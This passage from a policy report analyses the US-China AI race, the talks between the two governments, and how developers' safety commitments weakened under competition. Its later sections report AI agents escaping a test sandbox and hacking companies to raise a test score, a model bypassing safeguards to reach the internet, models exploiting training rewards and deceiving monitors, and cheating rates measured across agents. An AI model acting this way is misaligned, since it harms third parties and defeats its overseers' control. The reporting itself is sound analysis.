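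- The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI through the economy, partly because of the country's demographic problems.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without choosing one.

The Chinese term for AGI translates more closely as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a machine that surpasses people. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the government still thought about AI much as it had six years earlier, as a means to its economic, political and social goals.

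Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a headline in which Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for AGI, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world, whereas most American developers are trying to reach it with larger language models.

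Transformer doubts that the Chinese companies can do what they say they will, because Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares a small Chinese developer with the best-known American one. Alibaba's three-year plan for cloud and AI infrastructure is worth about four times Microsoft's investment, although not all of the money is for AGI.

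Government documents are also imperfect evidence, because a state that was racing might not announce it. A large secret programme would need enormous computing power, which is hard to hide. Transformer found no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power. The national data-centre plan under discussion in 2026 and the state chip fund's investment in DeepSeek make that finding less certain, but neither shows that the government's goal is AGI, since factories and hospitals need data centres too.

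In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That fits the evidence about the Chinese government. It is competing hard in AI, but in its published plans it does not treat being first to a particular system as worth extra danger.

### "Dangerous fiction" or real contest

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than the 2018 paper. He calls the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it misrepresents what China is doing and could bring about the race it describes. There is a little evidence that it could. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the opening line of the American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark, but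 it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about.

The opposing view is that even a short lead could become permanent. Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning step by step:

1. AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves, so progress accelerates.
2. The leader's advantage then grows faster than a rival can close it.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including protection against nuclear missiles.
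4. It can then disarm its rivals, or force them to stop their own programmes, at little cost to itself.

The second step is easier to see with numbers. If ability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 19% more capable than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as capable. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

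The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but rivals can steal software or train their models on the leader's outputs. Even with a large technical advantage, the leader might not be able to disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing so. The argument also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. If it can't, the first country to build a superintelligence could lose along with everyone else.

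In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He therefore disagrees with people like Aschenbrenner less about whether a decisive lead is possible than about what China is doing now and how it would respond to an American sprint. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and wanted the United States to be well ahead by then, while Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that American talk and policy will cause the party to wake up.

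Rendall and colleagues accept that a race may be coming but argue against joining it, for three reasons. First, at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Second, a race could cause a war. A government that believed its rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage might attack first, or risk nuclear war as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. AI makes misjudgments of a rival's strength more likely because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Third, haste would make countries more likely to lose control of AI.

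They also give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. A cyberattack on a rival's programme might fail, and politicians tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. However, that disbelief would also make governments slower to guard against losing control.

The strongest argument against slowing down is that a competitor a few months behind will take the lead if the leader stops for long enough, even if the competitor is only trying to sell better software. The United States could therefore lose its lead by pausing even if the Chinese government isn't racing towards AGI. But an agreement is more plausible if the Chinese government isn't racing, because a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth has less to lose by accepting limits on the most dangerous systems.

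### The safety rules each state adopted

China has binding rules for AI services, although people in the American debate often assumed that it would leave its developers alone. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Much of the text concerns political content, and the measures do not cover systems that a company uses only internally. They slow Chinese companies somewhat but do little about loss of control, which could begin with a model that nobody has released.

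The American federal government has relied on promises since it revoked Biden's order. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits and protections against models unexpectedly gaining access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

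The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December with six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the White House said the signatories would each hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures are more relevant to loss of control than China's content rules, but the deadlines are voluntary and companies can miss them without breaking the law.

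Chinese researchers now take a much larger part in international discussion of AI safety than they did at the Asilomar conference, where Ding found only one participant from a Chinese institution. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, specialises in AI safety. In 2026 two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel in Washington about international co-operation, and some conservatives criticised Sanders for it. An American government looking for Chinese counterparts could therefore find them, although taking part in discussions does not necessarily lead to safer systems.

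### Talks between the two governments

Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, the talks resumed alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on 21 September 2026, days before Xi visited Washington. Trump had recently asked American companies not to slow down. He wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, and said this was China's position too. Xi put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control.

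The leaders met in Washington on 24 September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American accounts in the table come from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and from later remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Chinese accounts come from official statements described in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

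| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to use the term | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military AI (November) | Humans must take part in any major military decision | AI should stay under human control, with no specific military limits |
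| Wider safety measures (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More co-operation on AI |

The incident channel is the firmest result, because both governments confirmed it in writing. It could help if, for example, an AI system in one country broke into computers in the other and officials had to establish quickly that it was not an attack. ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin and said that most governments have no AI department for a foreign official to call.

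The military agreement is much less firm. Bessent announced it on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that it appeared in no written statement. It covers more than the nuclear pledge of 2024, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. An officer might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation and let software choose the targets.

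Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November and said of the technology that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. A day earlier he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants an arrangement between two powers rather than an international body, but such an arrangement leaves little room for other countries.

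Xi has publicly argued the opposite. In July he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and promoted open-source models for developing nations, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such co-operation would also benefit China commercially, since its companies make the best open-weight models. Both governments therefore describe AI in ways that favour their own industries.

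Competition continued throughout the talks. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Bessent said afterwards that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

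In *Racing to Ruin*, competitors need to be able to check whether their rivals have slowed down before they can safely stop. Nothing the two sides have announced would let either government do this. An incident channel carries only what one side chooses to report. Before the Shenzhen trip, Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two countries share the best ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Common tests would be a modest start on verification, because inspectors would first need to agree on what to measure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

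## AI developers' safety commitments under competition

AI developers can also promise to restrain themselves without waiting for governments. The best-known such promise is in the Charter that OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published in April 2018. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

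OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The clause did not specify who would judge a rival's values or chances of success, so presumably OpenAI would have. OpenAI has never announced that any project met the conditions, and nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise with billions of dollars of investors' money at stake.

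In the 2013 racing model, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, so a runner-up that withdraws makes the race safer. But OpenAI promised to withdraw only in favour of a project that was already careful, which is the less dangerous case. The promise did not cover what to do about a reckless one.

OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023 as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left the promise out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. A company that wants many people to have AGI has little reason to hand its work to a single rival.

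### If a rival is careless

Since 2023 developers have put their main promises into safety frameworks. These documents list dangerous capabilities, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, and the safeguards a company will have in place before it releases or continues developing a model that has them. The three leading American developers have each written about what happens if others do less:

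| Company and version | Position if rivals have weaker safeguards | Conditions or qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its own requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system | Must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Does not promise to delay, and may argue that its models add little to the existing danger | Must publish a comparison with competitors and get approval from its board and an independent trust |
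| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May make its own adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopt similar measures | Treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

Apart from an exception for rivals, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI added the exception in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. The exception may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after finding that its coming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

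Google DeepMind (2025) reasoned that some precautions benefit society much less if only one developer takes them. The company has since revised its safety framework twice. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considered the April 2026 version an improvement but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

All three positions rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what others have already created. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second such model may make little difference. But marginal risk works much less well as an argument about loss of control. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system, the second raises the overall risk from 10% to 19%, almost as much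 as it would if the first did not exist.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In a footnote, however, Anthropic qualified this commitment by saying it might lower its requirements if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

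Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it weakened the promise because of competition it expected.

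The policy now contains separate promises for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The promises depend on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
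- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close competitor with poor safeguards, which is the dangerous situation in models of AI races. In April Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in such cases, and the wording is now that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The decision is left to its managers, and also to its board and the trust if marginal risk is a major part of the managers' case.

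The first two promises already matter because Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But they probably do not oblige Anthropic to delay. A Google manager said in September that Google was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was alone. There is also no public evidence that every competitor could show its models to be safe.

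The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but argued that people had relied on the old promises. Breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other later. This is a serious problem if, as in *Racing to Ruin*, competitors stop only when they think their rivals will respond. But a promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure was not a sound basis for trust.

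### What insiders have said about slowing down

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he too would prefer to go more slowly, but that foreign rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace. Amodei thought he and Hassabis could work something out if the choice were up to only the two of them.

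Six months later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI's own statement said that the world might "at some point" need to pace AI (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

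A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The incident was one of two reasons that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave in September for slowing down. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over computers across the internet. His other reason was that since about that summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

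1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

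Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak to reveal much about how later ones might go wrong. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, which was predictable because the plan also kept American export controls.

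Employees gave a more alarming account on 24 November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that exploited flaws in their training rewards and gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

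Amodei and Altman know much about the pressures on their companies, but they also have an interest in how others see them. A chief executive who blames competition for haste makes his own decisions look unavoidable, and industry-wide rules may benefit the companies already ahead. The anonymous employees have less to gain, but outsiders cannot check what they saw. As with Uber, a concern for profit is also not quite evidence that a company is in a race.

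### What the companies changed

Documented changes in testing and safeguards are harder to find than statements about competitive pressure, and companies usually gave other reasons for them. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough testing and better methods. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model, arguing that such thefts had little effect on the risks the standard addressed. Both changes made the rules less demanding, but they could reflect either haste or careful learning from experience.

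The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become significantly shorter since GPT-4, which is closer to what the racing argument predicts. But OpenAI had also automated part of its testing, so a shorter review did not necessarily include proportionately fewer tests.

The clearest changes in late 2026 were toward caution. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

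Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several leaders of the teams that build its models. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

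These steps are small compared with the danger Amodei described. He had said that an extra year or two was needed to reduce the risk greatly, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The release pause also followed months of updates to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But delays are costly, so they are better evidence of a company's priorities than an essay is.

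### Which rival exerts the pressure

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he put the gap with Chinese models at rarely more than 6–12 months, so the same delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that gap. On his figures, an American company that slows down alone is at greater risk of losing its lead to another American company than to a Chinese one.

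The difference is less clear if the lag is 93 days, as Raschka estimates, since six weeks is nearly half of that. Both calculations also overstate the effect of a delay, since a company that delays one training run can continue other work.

The events of November fit the view that the nearest rivals are American. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. In September, Alberto had described the frontier as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was close enough to take first place during a six-week delay.

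China matters more when all the American companies consider slowing down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But Anthropic has written that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier models. A larger lead makes China a weaker reason to reject a short joint slowdown. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the American lead was larger than Amodei believed and that the United States had other ways to hold China back.

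A joint American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers, as happens to the follower in Gan's example. In *America First*, the newsletter author mtslive made a similar argument about open models but admitted it was speculative. If the argument is right, a slowdown of a few months is less risky than the gap in months suggests, but an indefinite one is still unsafe.

Rivalry among American companies and rivalry with China need different remedies. American law could impose the same waiting period on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so none of them would lose ground to another by obeying it, but the law would not bind Chinese developers. The 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes is close to Raschka's estimate of how far Chinese developers lag. However, an American company would not fall behind by the whole waiting period, because its staff could continue their research with older models.

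### Commitments by Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published much less about how they would handle extreme risks. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI, promised to write safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. None of the twelve was Chinese, though several companies from other countries had not published theirs either.

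DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through a domestic industry alliance. These included testing models by attacking them and having dedicated safety teams. These promises of good practice are much less specific than a document that names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires.

Foreign governments have done some of the missing evaluations, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3. The model's low score for cyberattacks suggests a smaller immediate danger, but does not show how carefully Moonshot AI tested it before release. Kimi's weights are public, so users can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw the model if someone later discovers a problem.

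Chinese companies that publish no safety framework may still test as much as companies that publish one. Chinese law requires a security assessment for many public AI services, and a company may do more than it publishes. But under policies like Anthropic's, the promise to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. Such evidence is almost impossible to obtain if a Chinese developer publishes nothing. Chinese developers could therefore influence American precautions by publishing more about their own.

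### Different choices under the same competition

Competition alone does not decide how careful companies are, since the leading American developers do not all behave alike. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general use because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A lead in this market lasts only a few months, and Anthropic waited about two before releasing a model of the same class, with safeguards, on 9 June.

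Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had listed less than two weeks earlier, but it does not support the idea that investors always demand speed.

Companies also copy each other's precautions, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. His account is self-interested, but other companies did follow Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. The copying may be shallow, though, because according to thezvi, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators the full employee-like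 access it promised. Amodei also acknowledges that if Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, it pushes its rivals to go faster.

The widest differences are in the models' behaviour. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7, from Musk's xAI, in 50.9%. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so differences this large suggest that a developer's own choices matter a great deal.

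The results do not rank the companies by how careful they are, though. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model cheated least, but a few months earlier the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score.
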